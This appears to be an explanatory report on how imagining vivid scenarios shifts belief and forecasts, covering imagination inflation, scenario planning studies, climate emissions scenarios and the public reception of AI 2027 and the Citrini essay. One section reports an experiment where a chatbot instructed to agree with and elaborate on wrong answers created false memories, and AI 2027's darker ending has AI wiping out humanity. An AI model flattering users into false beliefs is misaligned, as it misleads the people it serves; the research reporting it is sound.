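Someone who worries about losing a job is likely to picture it many times. In Anderson's experiment on giving blood, participants were told not to imagine exactly the same event twice, so those who imagined giving blood more often also thought of more ways it could happen. In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) examined what happens when people imagine the same event repeatedly.

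Thirty students at Boston University listed people, places and objects they knew, and the researchers combined these at random. One combination might be a particular friend, a baseball stadium and a mobile phone. For each of 90 combinations, the student had 12.5 seconds to imagine an event that could happen in the next five years. A third of the events were pleasant, a third unpleasant and a third neutral. The next day the students imagined half of the events four times and the other half once, and rated how plausible each one was.

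*Coming to Grips With the Past* (De Brigard, Szpunar and Schacter, 2013) used almost the same procedure for alternatives to past events. In one example, someone who had missed a film because a friend's credit card didn't work imagined that the card had worked. The researchers again analysed the answers of 30 students. The table gives the average plausibility from both experiments, on a scale from 1 to 5.

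| Kind of event | Imagined once | Imagined four times |
|---|---|---|
| Future, pleasant | 2.47 | 2.81 |
| Future, unpleasant | 2.27 | 2.77 |
| Future, neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 |
| Past, turning out better than it did | 2.89 | 2.59 |
| Past, turning out worse than it did | 3.02 | 2.86 |
| Past, different but no better or worse | 3.93 | 3.86 |

Repeatedly imagining emotional future events made them seem more plausible. Neutral future events also seemed slightly more plausible, but that small rise could easily be chance. When people repeatedly imagined alternatives to past events, those alternatives seemed less plausible.

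Plausibility ratings rose the most for unpleasant future events. At the end of the experiment, Szpunar and Schacter asked half of the students what share of their daily experiences over the next five years would be of each kind. On average, they expected 18% to be unpleasant and 44% neutral. After one round of imagining, the plausibility ratings followed the same order, with unpleasant events lowest. After four rounds the ratings no longer differed, even though the students seem to have known that unpleasant encounters would be rarer.

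Ease explains only part of this. Students whose plausibility ratings rose more also reported larger increases in ease and detail, but the rise in plausibility was most closely linked to how emotionally aroused they felt. These are correlations across 30 people, so they don't establish causes. The experiment with alternatives to the past is better evidence against a simple account based on ease, because four rounds of imagining made those alternatives easier to picture and more detailed, as with future events, but less plausible.

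De Brigard and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because people can compare an imagined past event with their memory of what happened. Someone who imagines that the credit card worked also remembers that it didn't, and the more closely they imagine it working, the more they notice what would have had to be different. People have no memory of a future event, so imagining it in more detail doesn't reveal any conflict.

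If this is right, people should also resist the effect of repeated imagining when they know enough about the future to notice that an event conflicts with it. *Repeated simulation increases belief in the future occurrence of uncertain events* (Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau, 2023) tested this with everyday events. In the first experiment, 32 young adults read a list of 46 events, such as going for a bike ride or visiting a museum. Each person chose five that suited their plans for the next month and five that didn't. They imagined each event three times and rated, from 1 to 7, how much they believed it would happen.

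The ratings didn't change for either kind of event, although participants called up the scenes faster each time and reported more detail. Ratings of the plausible events had little room to rise, because most people already believed in them firmly. Ratings of the implausible events had plenty of room to rise, but the data for those events were about seven times more likely if repetition had no effect than if it had one.

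In the second experiment, 69 people named five events they were sure would happen within a month and five they were unsure about. Belief in the uncertain events rose with repetition. By the third round, the odds of a higher rating were 75% greater than in the first. For example, if 30% of the first ratings had been 5 or above, 43% of the third ratings would have been. Belief in the events people were sure about did not change.

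Because participants rated each event three times, some of the rise could come from repeated rating rather than repeated imagining. Szpunar and Schacter had avoided this by asking for only one rating per event. But repeated rating doesn't explain why ratings changed only for the uncertain events. When Garcia Jimenez and colleagues controlled for changes in ease or detail, repetition had no further effect on belief. So ease seems to matter, but mainly when people's own knowledge doesn't give a clear answer. Most people who ask chatbots about wars, market crashes and redundancies are uncertain about them, so repetition could affect what they believe about these events.

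### Imagining the past

Psychologists have studied how imagination affects memory more thoroughly than how it affects forecasts. During the 1990s some therapists encouraged patients to imagine abuse that they couldn't remember, and researchers worried that this could create false memories. In 1996 Maryanne Garry, Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues coined the term "imagination inflation" for the effect in which imagining a past event makes people more confident that it happened.

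Researchers asked 38 students how sure they were that each of 40 events had happened to them in childhood, such as breaking a window with a hand. The scale ran from 1, "definitely did not happen", to 8, "definitely did happen". Two weeks later, the students imagined four of eight events they had rated as unlikely. The researchers then pretended to have lost the first questionnaires and asked everyone to fill them in again. Confidence rose for 34% of the imagined events and 25% of those not imagined.

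Confidence in a quarter of the events therefore rose without any imagining, most likely because of regression to the mean. When someone fills in a long questionnaire, some answers come out too low because the person was distracted or misread the question. A researcher who selects the lowest answers will include many of these errors, and those answers tend to rise when the person answers again. *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* (Brewin and Andrews, 2016) cites a study in which confidence rose for events people had first rated as unlikely and fell for those they had rated as likely, as expected from regression to the mean.

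Regression can't easily explain the gap between 34% and 25%, though. It should raise confidence in imagined and unimagined events by about the same amount, at least if researchers assign events to the two groups fairly. Brewin and Andrews also examined nine datasets that had a significant effect and usable averages. Confidence in the unimagined events rose in five and fell in four. If regression were the main cause of the effect, confidence in those events should have risen in nearly all nine.

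The effect appears to be real but small. Brewin and Andrews found 17 sets of data with a valid test, and 11 showed a significant effect. In 13 of the 14 that reported averages before and after, imagining an event raised people's confidence that it had happened by one point or less on the scale, after subtracting any change for events they hadn't imagined. Average confidence usually stayed in the lower half of the scale, so most people still thought the event probably hadn't happened, but they were less sure than before. Three studies varied how many times people imagined an event, up to five, and found that repetition had no significant effect.

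Some of the rise could come from true memories that people recover when they think harder about their childhood. Giuliana Mazzoni and Amina Memon tested this with a medical procedure that doctors in the participants' country had never used. Confidence still rose, but by less than half a point. The largest effect in the review, a rise of more than three points, came from a study that used vaguer events, such as giving someone a present for no special reason. Brewin and Andrews suspect that many of those participants remembered something real.

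Dudek and Polczyk (2025), in *Memory distrust and imagination inflation*, asked who is most at risk. Their study is a registered report, so the journal reviewed the plan before they collected the data. Each of the 279 participants imagined three of six childhood events, chosen at random, and the other three served as a comparison. This design guards against the regression problem.

Before imagining the events, half of the participants did tasks that undermined their trust in their memory, including false feedback that they had done badly on a word test. This didn't make them more susceptible to imagination inflation, though Dudek and Polczyk had expected it to, at least when participants also received cues that helped them tell imagined events from real ones. People who generally distrusted their memories were no more susceptible than others either. A reader's confidence in their memory is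 therefore a poor guide to whether imagining will affect them.

### Chatbots and edited images

Other people can influence memory much more strongly than imagination alone can. In some experiments, researchers tell participants about an invented childhood event and support it with false testimony from their families or with doctored photographs. Brewin and Andrews calculate that 47% of participants then have some experience of remembering the event, although only 15% are likely to have what researchers would call a full memory.

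In 2024 Samantha Chan, Pat Pataranutaporn, Loftus and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could have a similar influence. They showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery, then asked most of them a set of questions that included misleading ones. One implied that the robbers had arrived by car, when they had come on foot. Some participants answered a written survey, some a chatbot with a fixed script, and some a chatbot that ran on a language model. The researchers had instructed this last chatbot to agree with people's answers, including wrong ones, and elaborate on them.

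The language-model chatbot produced more than three times as many false memories as no questioning at all, and 1.7 times as many as the survey. It misled people on 36% of the misleading questions. A week later, the number of false memories had not fallen. Since the survey contained the same misleading questions, much of the difference between it and the chatbot probably arose because the chatbot agreed with wrong answers and added details. An interviewer who didn't confirm wrong answers might have produced fewer false memories.

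Later that year, Pataranutaporn, Chan, Loftus and colleagues showed another 200 people a set of photographs, then showed them the set again, either unchanged or in a version that AI had altered. People who saw videos that AI had made from altered photographs reported about twice as many false memories as people who saw the unchanged photographs, and were more confident in them.

In a 2025 follow-up by the same group, 180 people read an article. Some then read a summary of it, and others discussed it with a chatbot. The summary and the chatbot each had an accurate version and a version that added false details. The misleading summary created false memories, but the misleading chatbot created more. Conversation therefore seems to strengthen the effect of false information, though this chatbot had instructions to mislead, unlike one that writes a scenario at a user's request.

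These three experiments are closer to the misinformation effect than to imagination inflation in the strict sense. In the misinformation effect, false information that people receive after an event gets into their memory of it. The participants here had seen a video, a photograph or an article, and the AI then gave them something false about it.

### From memories to forecasts

Dudek and Polczyk describe two explanations of imagination inflation, but only one applies readily to forecasts. In that explanation, people misread familiarity. An event they have recently imagined comes to mind easily, and they take that ease as a sign that it really happened. Someone estimating the chance of a market crash could make the same mistake, and Carroll proposed roughly this explanation for elections.

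The other explanation is that people confuse the sources of their memories and take something they imagined for something they experienced. This can't happen with a future event, because nobody thinks they remember one. But the claims handler might make a related error if she read in a chatbot's story that a rival insurer had cut half its staff, and months later remembered it as something from the news. She would then use this false memory as evidence in an honest forecast. The chatbot experiments are more relevant to this error than to the effect of picturing a future event.

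People can also check an imagined past event in ways they can't check a forecast. They can compare an imagined childhood accident with what they know of their childhood, and sometimes with photographs or a parent's account. Brewin and Andrews add that people may hesitate to believe in the event because they remember imagining it. Someone who reads a finished story didn't invent it and may have less reason to hesitate, though none of these experiments tests that. De Brigard and colleagues point out that there is no actual event to compare with an imagined future. A reader who knows the base rate can compare the story with that, but a base rate is a number and doesn't contradict any particular detail of the story.

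The sizes of these effects can't be converted into changes in estimated probability. One point on an eight-point confidence scale doesn't correspond to any number of percentage points, and three times as many false memories doesn't mean an estimate three times as high. Even the experiments on repeated future imagining measured plausibility or belief. Szpunar and Schacter chose plausibility because they feared that likelihood ratings for such novel events would all sit near the bottom of the scale. An event can become much more plausible to someone who would still give it a probability of 1%.

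## Do scenario exercises improve forecasts or distort them?

Companies and governments ask people to imagine detailed futures in the hope of improving their judgment. In scenario planning, a group writes several different stories about the future and checks how its plans would fare in each. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, trace the practice to the 1950s, when government agencies in the United States and France began using it for decisions whose effects would last decades. Shell adopted it in the late 1960s, and the planner Pierre Wack became its best-known advocate there. Other companies grew interested after Shell responded well to the sudden rise in oil prices in 1973. By 1981, 38% of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies, reported using scenario planning.

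Scenario planners claim that considering several futures makes managers question their assumptions and prepare for a wider range of events, but they don't claim to forecast. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, by Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, describes the standard method. A group lists the forces that bear on a question and links them into diagrams of cause and effect. It picks the two diagrams with the most uncertain and important outcomes, and gives each outcome two extreme but plausible values. The group then writes a story for each of the four combinations, without assigning probabilities to the stories.

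If imagining an event makes it seem more likely, detailed stories about four different futures could make all four seem more likely, even though at most one can happen.

### Canada and Japan

Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts for almost 20 years and described the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. The review *Mind Wide Open* recounts that he also tested how scenario exercises affected such experts, by having them imagine a range of futures for Canada, including its break-up, and for the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, their probabilities for all the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. After the Canadian exercise, the total averaged 158%.

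The experts had started with a general idea, the break-up of Canada, and added details. In one version Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces stay with Ontario and Alberta considers joining the United States. Tetlock wrote that with such vivid images "it becomes increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus". Support theory predicts that people's probabilities will add up to more than 100% when they spell out each possibility in detail and judge it separately.

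Dividing every estimate by 1.58 would bring the total back to 100% and turn a judgment of 40% into one of 25%, but it wouldn't restore the original balance between the outcomes. LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of the book of the same name, reports that imagining a scenario raised its judged probability more when the scenario involved change than when it kept things as they were. More detail also made the effect worse.

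Tetlock divided experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most events with one big theory, and "foxes", who combine many ideas and doubt their own conclusions. Foxes were generally more accurate, but the exercise distorted their estimates more than those of hedgehogs, and the distortion was greatest among foxes who specialised in the topic. When Tetlock pointed out the impossible totals, hedgehogs tended to go back to their original estimates, while foxes moved towards the relative probabilities they had formed during the exercise.

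Another of Tetlock's results suggests why. When events proved experts wrong, foxes changed their minds by 59% of the amount that probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19%. This willingness to revise their views helps foxes when they get new evidence, but in a scenario exercise they may have revised their views in response to stories they made up themselves.

The exercise also seems to have made the forecasts less accurate, because experts raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen. This is weaker evidence of distortion than totals such as 158%, which are wrong whatever happens. LeCompte describes the evidence on accuracy as limited, and it concerns only two countries. Canada stayed together, but Quebec's voters rejected independence by only about one percentage point in 1995, so the outcome doesn't show that a higher estimate for a break-up was unreasonable.

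People tend to remember their old forecasts as more accurate than they were, and scenario exercises about past conditions did partly correct experts' memories of what they had predicted. But when the experts moved on to alternative histories, their probabilities again added up to far more than 100%.

### Using one bias against another

Paul Schoemaker, who writes about scenario planning, accepted in 1993 that scenarios exploit biases such as the conjunction fallacy, but he thought this could be useful because it might counteract overconfidence. In two of his four experiments, he tested how scenarios affected the ranges people gave for uncertain quantities, and in the other two he tested whether their beliefs were consistent.

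Suppose a manager is 90% sure that next year's sales will be between 95 and 105 units, but managers who give such narrow ranges are right only half the time. She then reads vivid stories about a boom and a slump. Both outcomes now seem more likely to her, so she widens her range to 80–120. Her new range may be more accurate even if she widened it for bad reasons.

Schoemaker's MBA students gave wider ranges for figures such as profit margins after they used scenarios. But Phadnis and colleagues point out that he had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges simply because he asked them again. In a 1996 study that had a control group, Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek found that psychology undergraduates instead became more confident in forecasts of figures such as Chicago's murder rate after reading one or more scenarios. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that familiarity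 might also explain the different results, since the MBA students had chosen business questions they knew.

Even if scenarios widen people's ranges, this helps only those who start out giving too little probability to extreme outcomes. But Tetlock's experts generally overestimated the chances of rare events and of change when they judged specific events. If a vivid scenario raised those estimates further, it would make the error worse. The same exercise could give the manager a better range for her sales but a worse estimate of the chance of a strike.

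### Experts judging real investments

Phadnis and colleagues studied whether scenarios affect people who make real decisions. They ran workshops at American transport agencies, which were choosing roads, railways, ports and other projects for the next 30 years. The participants included company owners, executives and government planners, and the agencies had told them their views would count.

Each participant first said whether the agency should make each investment, and how confident they were. The researchers then grouped participants by kind of organisation and randomly assigned each member of a group to one of three or four scenarios. Participants read their scenario, watched a video about it, discussed it and decided which investments would be useful in it. They answered the original questions again, and then a third time after learning about all the scenarios.

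Learning about several scenarios didn't make the experts more or less confident overall. At a port, their average confidence was 81.1% before the workshop and 81.4% after it, although 69.5% of the individual judgments changed. At a state transport department, 55.1% of judgments changed, again with no clear change in overall confidence. There was no control group, so it's unclear how many judgments would have changed anyway over a few days.

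A single scenario had a clearer effect. The port's experts changed 288 of 404 judgments after studying one scenario. When they changed their judgment of an investment that was useful in their scenario, 63% of the changes were more favourable, compared with 47% of all changes. When the investment was wasteful in their scenario, 69% of the changes were less favourable, compared with 53% of all changes.

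The questions were about the next 30 years, whatever happened in them, and the experts were randomly assigned to scenarios, so an expert's assignment was no evidence that the scenario would come true. The experts may still have learned something useful about an investment, such as a weakness they hadn't considered. But some of them probably also gave too much weight to the scenario they had spent the morning studying. Phadnis and colleagues didn't ask how likely anyone thought the scenarios were, so their results can't separate these explanations. The experts' own votes also determined which investments counted as useful or wasteful, which could make the link look somewhat stronger than it was.

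Experts were less likely to change judgments they had been certain of at the start. At the port, they changed 37% of those judgments, about half the overall rate. Garcia Jimenez and colleagues found a similar pattern with everyday events, where repeated imagining raised belief only in events people were unsure about.

### Best cases and worst cases

People often present an optimistic scenario next to a pessimistic one to avoid favouring one future. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal tested this approach with 68 business students at Bilkent University in Turkey (*When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, 2019). The students saw graphs of weekly demand for six phones and tablets over the past 20 weeks. They forecast the next week's demand for each product and decided how many to make, with a limit of 750 units in all.

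The researchers generated the graphs by adding random noise to a constant demand of 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125. One group saw only the graphs. The other two also read a pair of short scenarios for each product, worded mildly for one group and strongly for the other. In one pair, good reviews and the state of the economy might raise demand for a phone, while a dispute with a supplier might lower it.

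| What the students received | Average forecast error (units) | Expected sales from their production plans (units) |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs only | 16.9 | 665 |
| Graphs and mildly worded scenarios | 24.3 | 628 |
| Graphs and strongly worded scenarios | 23.4 | 643 |

Commercial forecasting software had an average error of 10.7 units, and making 125 of each product would have led to expected sales of 696. The scenarios made the students' forecasts worse, which seems to have made their production plans worse too. When Goodwin and colleagues replaced each student's forecast with the software's but kept the student's adjustments for production, the groups no longer differed reliably.

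The students appear to have paid attention to whichever scenario matched the end of the graph. If demand had just risen, the optimistic story seemed to explain why, and they discounted the supplier dispute. For products with little random noise, each extra unit of demand in the last week raised forecasts by about 1.1 units among students without scenarios and 1.5 among those with them. The ideal figure was zero, because the last week's demand was only noise.

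The scenarios didn't reduce overconfidence either. Students estimated the chance that demand would be within 5% of their forecast. Even someone who correctly forecast 125 would have been that close only about 38% of the time for the steadier products and 20% for the more erratic ones. In all three groups, the students' answers implied that demand varied much less than it did. The students still gave the scenarios an average rating above 4 on a 5-point scale for usefulness in forecasting.

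This experiment was an unfavorable test of scenarios, because nothing in the stories affected demand. In a real company, a dispute with the supplier of a key part would be a good reason to expect lower sales. But since each student read reasons for both higher and lower demand, the two stories together gave them little reason to move their forecasts further in the direction of the last week's noise. Someone who asks a chatbot for the best and worst cases after a bad week on the stock market could make the same mistake by reading the pessimistic story as an explanation of the fall.

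### Asking for surprises

Derbyshire and colleagues worry more that scenarios are too conventional than that they inflate probabilities. Scenario planners ask for "plausible" rather than "probable" futures because they think this frees people from past experience. The researchers suspected that people understand the two words in much the same way, and published a test of this in 2025.

In one study, 264 graduates recruited online saw diagrams of the forces behind British house prices and deaths from COVID-19 in England. They saw the figures for August 2021 and then gave a high and a low value for a date in 2022. Some were asked for "probable" values, others for "plausible" or "surprising" ones.

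With the simpler of two diagrams of causes, the gap between the high and low values for house prices averaged about £66,000 for "probable", £100,000 for "plausible" and £174,000 for "surprising". "Surprising" also produced wider ranges for COVID-19 deaths, but the answers varied so much that a few enormous ones probably affected the average. "Plausible" produced somewhat wider ranges than "probable" for house prices, but not reliably wider ones for deaths. The more complicated diagram made no reliable difference to the ranges for house prices or deaths.

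This suggests that asking for "plausible" numbers is a poor way to get people to consider extremes. People asked for "surprising" numbers gave more surprising ones, but they may only have been following the instructions, so the result doesn't show that the word prepares anyone for a surprise. The researchers compared how wide the ranges were, and a wide range can be as badly calibrated as a narrow one.

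### Climate scenarios without probabilities

Climate science has the most public dispute over scenarios. Researchers need to know how much carbon dioxide people will emit over the next century, and they usually give climate models a few emissions scenarios without assigning probabilities to them.

Granger Morgan and David Keith argued in 2008 that detailed storylines make analysts overconfident, because each added detail makes a story seem more probable and makes it harder to think of other routes to the same outcome. In their view, a small set of vivid scenarios narrows the range of futures people consider, although scenario planners intend to widen it.

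In his talk *Uncertainty in Global and Regional Emissions from the Energy System*, Morgan explains that analysts can attach a probability to a region of possible futures but not to a single path through it. Like the exact sequence of coin tosses in the first section, any exact path for emissions has almost no chance of occurring. The useful question is how likely emissions are to fall within a range, such as between 40 and 60 billion tonnes a year in 2100.

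Researchers do not agree on how likely different levels of future CO2 emissions are. *Probabilistic Projections of Baseline 21st Century CO2 Emissions* (2019) offers a model for calculating the probabilities, but acknowledges this lack of consensus. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, who designed the newest set of scenarios, decline to give probabilities in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (2026) because the attempts so far depend on subjective judgments that many researchers don't share.

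The designers' own method still relies on rough probabilities. They define a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible likelihood, and they expect the highest and lowest scenarios to be less likely than those in between. So they could also give wide ranges, such as "between 2% and 15%", and say how much experts disagree. Even a wide range might suggest more knowledge than anyone has, but it may still be better than leaving readers, who know less than the designers, to guess the probabilities themselves.

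The history of the climate scenario RCP8.5 supports the argument for giving ranges. Modellers published it in 2011 as a high-emissions pathway with no new climate policy, in which coal use would grow about fivefold by 2100. Many researchers and journalists came to treat it as "business as usual", the future to expect if governments did nothing more. But it was at the high end of the scenarios without climate policy, which had an average warming of about 3.5°C by 2100, according to Skeptical Science's *On the death of RCP8.5*. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) gives a warming of 4.9°C for RCP8.5.

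Defenders of RCP8.5 had a reasonable point about total emissions. Eos' *The Debate over the United Nations Energy Emissions Projections* describes a study that counted emissions from land use as well as fossil fuels, and found that total emissions so far were slightly higher than in RCP8.5. For the climate, the total matters more than where the carbon comes from. However, emissions scenarios differ much less in their first years than in later decades, so a good early match is weak evidence that coal use will grow fivefold.

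The new set does not include such high emissions. Van Vuuren and colleagues say the emissions level in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, is implausible because renewable energy has become cheaper, countries have adopted climate policies and emissions have grown more slowly. Hausfather compares the two sets using the same simple climate model.

| | Previous set | New set |
|---|---|---|
| Warming by 2100 in the lowest scenario | 1.5°C | 1.6°C |
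| Warming by 2100 in the highest scenario | 4.7°C | 3.3°C |
| Carbon dioxide emitted from 2024 to 2100 in the highest scenario | about 7,600 billion tonnes | about 3,820 billion tonnes |

Someone who mistook the old highest scenario for a forecast might conclude that the outlook has improved enormously. Hausfather estimates that the gap between that scenario and the path implied by current policies is about 1.7°C, and that real progress accounts for only about 0.7°C of it. The rest exists because the old scenario was never very likely.

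The new set has a medium scenario in which governments keep the policies they had in 2025. Its designers warn that it isn't the most likely future. Readers may take it for one anyway, because it is in the middle and continues present policies. Hausfather also reports that it has a one-in-four chance of leading to more than 4°C of warming by 2150. This figure describes uncertainty about the climate if emissions follow the scenario. To find the overall chance of passing 4°C, one would have to divide the possible emissions into ranges and add up

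P(over 4°C) = sum over all ranges of P(over 4°C | range) × P(range)

For example, if emissions close to the medium scenario had a 40% probability, they would contribute about 10 percentage points to the total. Some researchers have published estimates of the second factor, P(range), but there is no consensus. A reader who remembers only "one in four" mistakes a conditional probability for an overall one, like the claims handler who takes the 80% for a single step as the chance of her whole story.

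Even people who know the difference can blur it. Pielke (2026), in *Fool Us Once*, a long-standing critic of RCP8.5, objected when Hausfather and the journalist David Wallace-Wells described the new scenarios as "forecasts" in the *New York Times* that September. Three weeks earlier, Hausfather's own guide had explained that the scenarios have no probabilities and that the medium one isn't the most likely. Pielke has also questioned whether the new highest scenario is plausible, in *Is the New HIGH Climate Scenario Plausible?*

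The climate dispute shows that people use scenarios as forecasts when no probabilities accompany them. It is weaker evidence about the effect of vividness. RCP8.5 was mainly a set of figures for climate models, and readers may have misunderstood it because of the phrase "business as usual" rather than because they could picture it. No experiment compared readers who saw the figures with readers who saw a story.

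### Does preparation need accurate probabilities?

Scenario planners can reply that their exercises are meant to prepare organisations for events they would otherwise miss, so forecast accuracy is the wrong test. An exercise could provide that preparation even if it made people worse at estimating probabilities.

Goodwin and Wright's *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* gives this reply its best support. They reviewed statistical models, expert judgment, prediction markets and other forecasting methods, and found fundamental weaknesses in all of them when the event is rare and important. There are too few past cases to estimate a probability or to check whether anyone's estimates are well calibrated. They recommend that organisations protect themselves against bad surprises while staying free to benefit from good ones, or challenge their own thinking, for example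 by appointing a devil's advocate. They also criticise scenario planning, because participants may base their stories on current economic conditions and the news.

Probabilities still matter when preparation costs money. Suppose a port could spend £1 million on a barrier that would prevent £50 million of flood damage. On average costs alone, the barrier is worth building if the chance of such a flood is above 2%. If the true chance is 5% and a scenario exercise leads managers to believe it is 10%, they build the barrier either way, so the overestimate does no harm. If the true chance is 0.5% and they come to believe it is 3%, they spend £1 million to prevent an average of £250,000 in damage. They may also neglect a more likely danger that the exercise didn't cover.

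Morgan therefore proposes that planners start with the decision and ask whether a different prediction would change it. If it wouldn't, they don't need the prediction. If it would, but nobody can predict precisely enough, they should look for options that work in many futures or that they can adopt in stages.

Phadnis and colleagues have some evidence that scenarios encourage such choices. In their third study, 27 experts at a federal transport agency recommended strategies for investing in 13 kinds of infrastructure. The share of recommendations for the least flexible strategy, which committed money to specific projects, fell from 65% to 50% after the experts considered several scenarios. Support for a more flexible strategy rose from 12% to 23%. But the study again had no control group, and the questionnaire drew attention to how flexible each strategy was. Flexibility also has drawbacks,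 and nobody has shown that the more flexible choices were better.

Shell's success in 1973 can't show whether scenario exercises improve forecasts, because it is one case and companies that planned for the wrong futures attract less attention. Phadnis and colleagues mention a study in which companies that used scenario planning grew faster and earned more, but note that stronger companies may be more likely to use it.

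A fair test would randomly assign similar teams to a scenario exercise or to equal time on another method, such as discussing base rates. Researchers would record each team's probabilities and spending plans before and after. They would then run the teams through many simulated years, with crises chosen by people who hadn't seen the scenarios, and add up each team's losses and the money it spent on dangers that never arrived. If the scenario teams had lower totals despite less accurate probabilities, the planners would be right that accuracy isn't the purpose of the exercise. If they did better only in the crises they had imagined, and worse in the others, the exercise would have shifted their attention without making them better prepared overall.

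## How have published scenarios about AI been read?

People, not language models, wrote the best-known scenarios about AI, but they still show how the public reacts when millions of people hear about a vivid story of the future that comes with a disclaimer.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how a fictional company, OpenBrain, builds AI agents that speed up AI research until they far surpass people. In the darker of two endings, the AI wipes out humanity. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander is a popular blogger who rewrote the team's material to make it engaging. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, and US Vice President JD Vance said he had read it.

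AI 2027 presents its authors' "best guess" about the future. They said they were aiming for predictive accuracy, but also called the story "one of many possible futures". Their website describes it as a "scenario forecast", which blurs the difference between a scenario and a forecast. The introduction doesn't give a probability for the story as a whole.

Many readers seem to have taken the year in the title as the date when the authors expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can. In November 2025, almost eight months after publication, the authors added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI and that their median years were somewhat later. A forecaster's median year is the year by which they think the event has a 50% chance of having happened.

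The table shows how two invented forecasters could share a most likely year but have different medians.

| Year AGI arrives | Forecaster A | A's running total | Forecaster B | B's running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% | 6% | 6% |
| 2027 | 25% | 35% | 15% | 21% |
| 2028 | 20% | 55% | 12% | 33% |
| 2029 | 12% | 67% | 10% | 43% |
| 2030 | 8% | 75% | 9% | 52% |
| Later, over many years | 25% | 100% | 48% | 100% |

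A and B can both truthfully say that 2027 is the most likely year for AGI to arrive. But A's median is 2028 and B's is 2030, and A gives AGI a 65% chance of arriving after 2027, while B gives it 79%.

The authors' own figures differed in a similar way. In comments on the blog of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, a reader accused Kokotajlo of telling everyone they had a year left, maybe two. Kokotajlo answered that his median had been 2028 and recalled that his co-author Eli Lifland's had been 2030 or 2032. The reader replied that many others had also taken 2027 as a confident forecast. That is one person's impression, but the authors' note suggests they had met the same misunderstanding elsewhere.

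### Objections to the story and its model

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that storytelling, rather than forecasting, made the scenario persuasive. He compared its readers to people who judge the Linda problem by how well the description fits. He also pointed out that an appendix gave forecasts from three sources for when AI would surpass human programmers. Only one put the chance of this happening by 2027 as high as 50%, and all three allowed for dates beyond 2050. Readers of the story alone would not have learned how uncertain those forecasts were.

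Marcus's own calculation is less convincing. He assumed that the story required eight unlikely events, gave each a 5% chance and treated them as independent, which gives the whole story a chance of about 1 in 26 billion. But the events are not independent, because AI that can do useful research would make later advances more likely. If each event had a 50% chance given the earlier ones, the story would have a 1 in 256 chance. Marcus is right that events will almost certainly not follow the exact story, but his figure depends almost entirely on the 5% he chose. It also leaves out other ways of reaching a similar outcome.

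Another criticism concerned the model the authors used to estimate when AI would surpass human programmers. The model tracked AI's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that AI can complete 80% of the time. In one version, the time horizon started at 15 minutes and doubled in 4.5 months, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. A computational physicist who examined the code pointed out what this implies:

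4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, wherever it starts. When someone reran the simulation starting from 15 billionths of a second instead of 15 minutes, the most likely date for AI to surpass human programmers was still in 2026. The forecasters gave this type of curve about 40% weight, and their original version allowed for no uncertainty about the 10%.

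One could defend the curve as an approximation for the few years before AI reaches the skill level the forecasters had chosen. Lifland accepted some criticisms and revised the model, but disagreed with others. A flawed model doesn't show that 2027 was a bad guess, because AI can progress quickly for reasons the model leaves out. But readers who trusted the story because it came with simulations had less reason to trust it than they thought, and few could have checked the code.

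The authors had two main arguments for writing in such detail. They said that a complete story helps people notice questions and connections they would otherwise miss, and that concrete claims let others check years later who was right. The second argument is stronger, since nobody can score a vague warning. But if a story gives no probabilities, readers can only count how many of its claims came true, not check whether the authors' confidence in each claim was well calibrated. The first argument is harder to assess, because when Tetlock's experts added detail to their scenarios, the probabilities they gave added up to far more than 100%.

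### The Citrini essay

On 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research and the writer Alap Shah published an essay, "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". In it, companies replace office workers with AI, the workers stop spending, unemployment reaches 10.2% and American share prices fall by 38%. According to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026), the social media post announcing the 7,000-word essay had 19 million views within a day.

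OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* reproduces the preface to Citrini's essay, in which Citrini wrote that "what follows is a scenario, not a prediction". Citrini said the essay's only aim was to model a possibility that others had neglected, and hoped it would prepare readers for "left tail risks", meaning unlikely but very bad outcomes. Citrini didn't say in the preface how unlikely these were. The preface then introduced the essay as a memo from June 2028, and the essay described the crisis as if it had already happened to real companies.

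On the Monday, share prices fell. The table compares the falls with what the essay described and with other news.

| Shares | Fall on 23 February | In the essay | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorDash, a food delivery company | Over 6.5% | New rivals built with AI destroy its profits | Weeks of worry about AI and technology shares |
| American Express | Over 6.5% | Card companies get into trouble | A fall across the financial sector |
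| KKR and Blackstone, investment firms | At least 6% | Software companies default on private loans | Another firm, Blue Owl, had limited withdrawals |
| IBM | 13% | No clear link | Anthropic said its AI could modernise old code that runs mainly on IBM computers |
| S&P 500, an index of large American companies | 1% | A 38% fall | Uncertainty about tariffs |

Most of the figures come from market reports in The Edge Singapore, which also mentioned the writer Nassim Taleb's warning about software company bankruptcies. The *Stock Market Update* of a financial news service linked the fall in KKR and Blackstone shares partly to Blue Owl. SiliconANGLE's *IBM, DoorDash shares drop as tech selloff continues* (2026) traced a series of falls in technology shares to new Anthropic products on 30 January.

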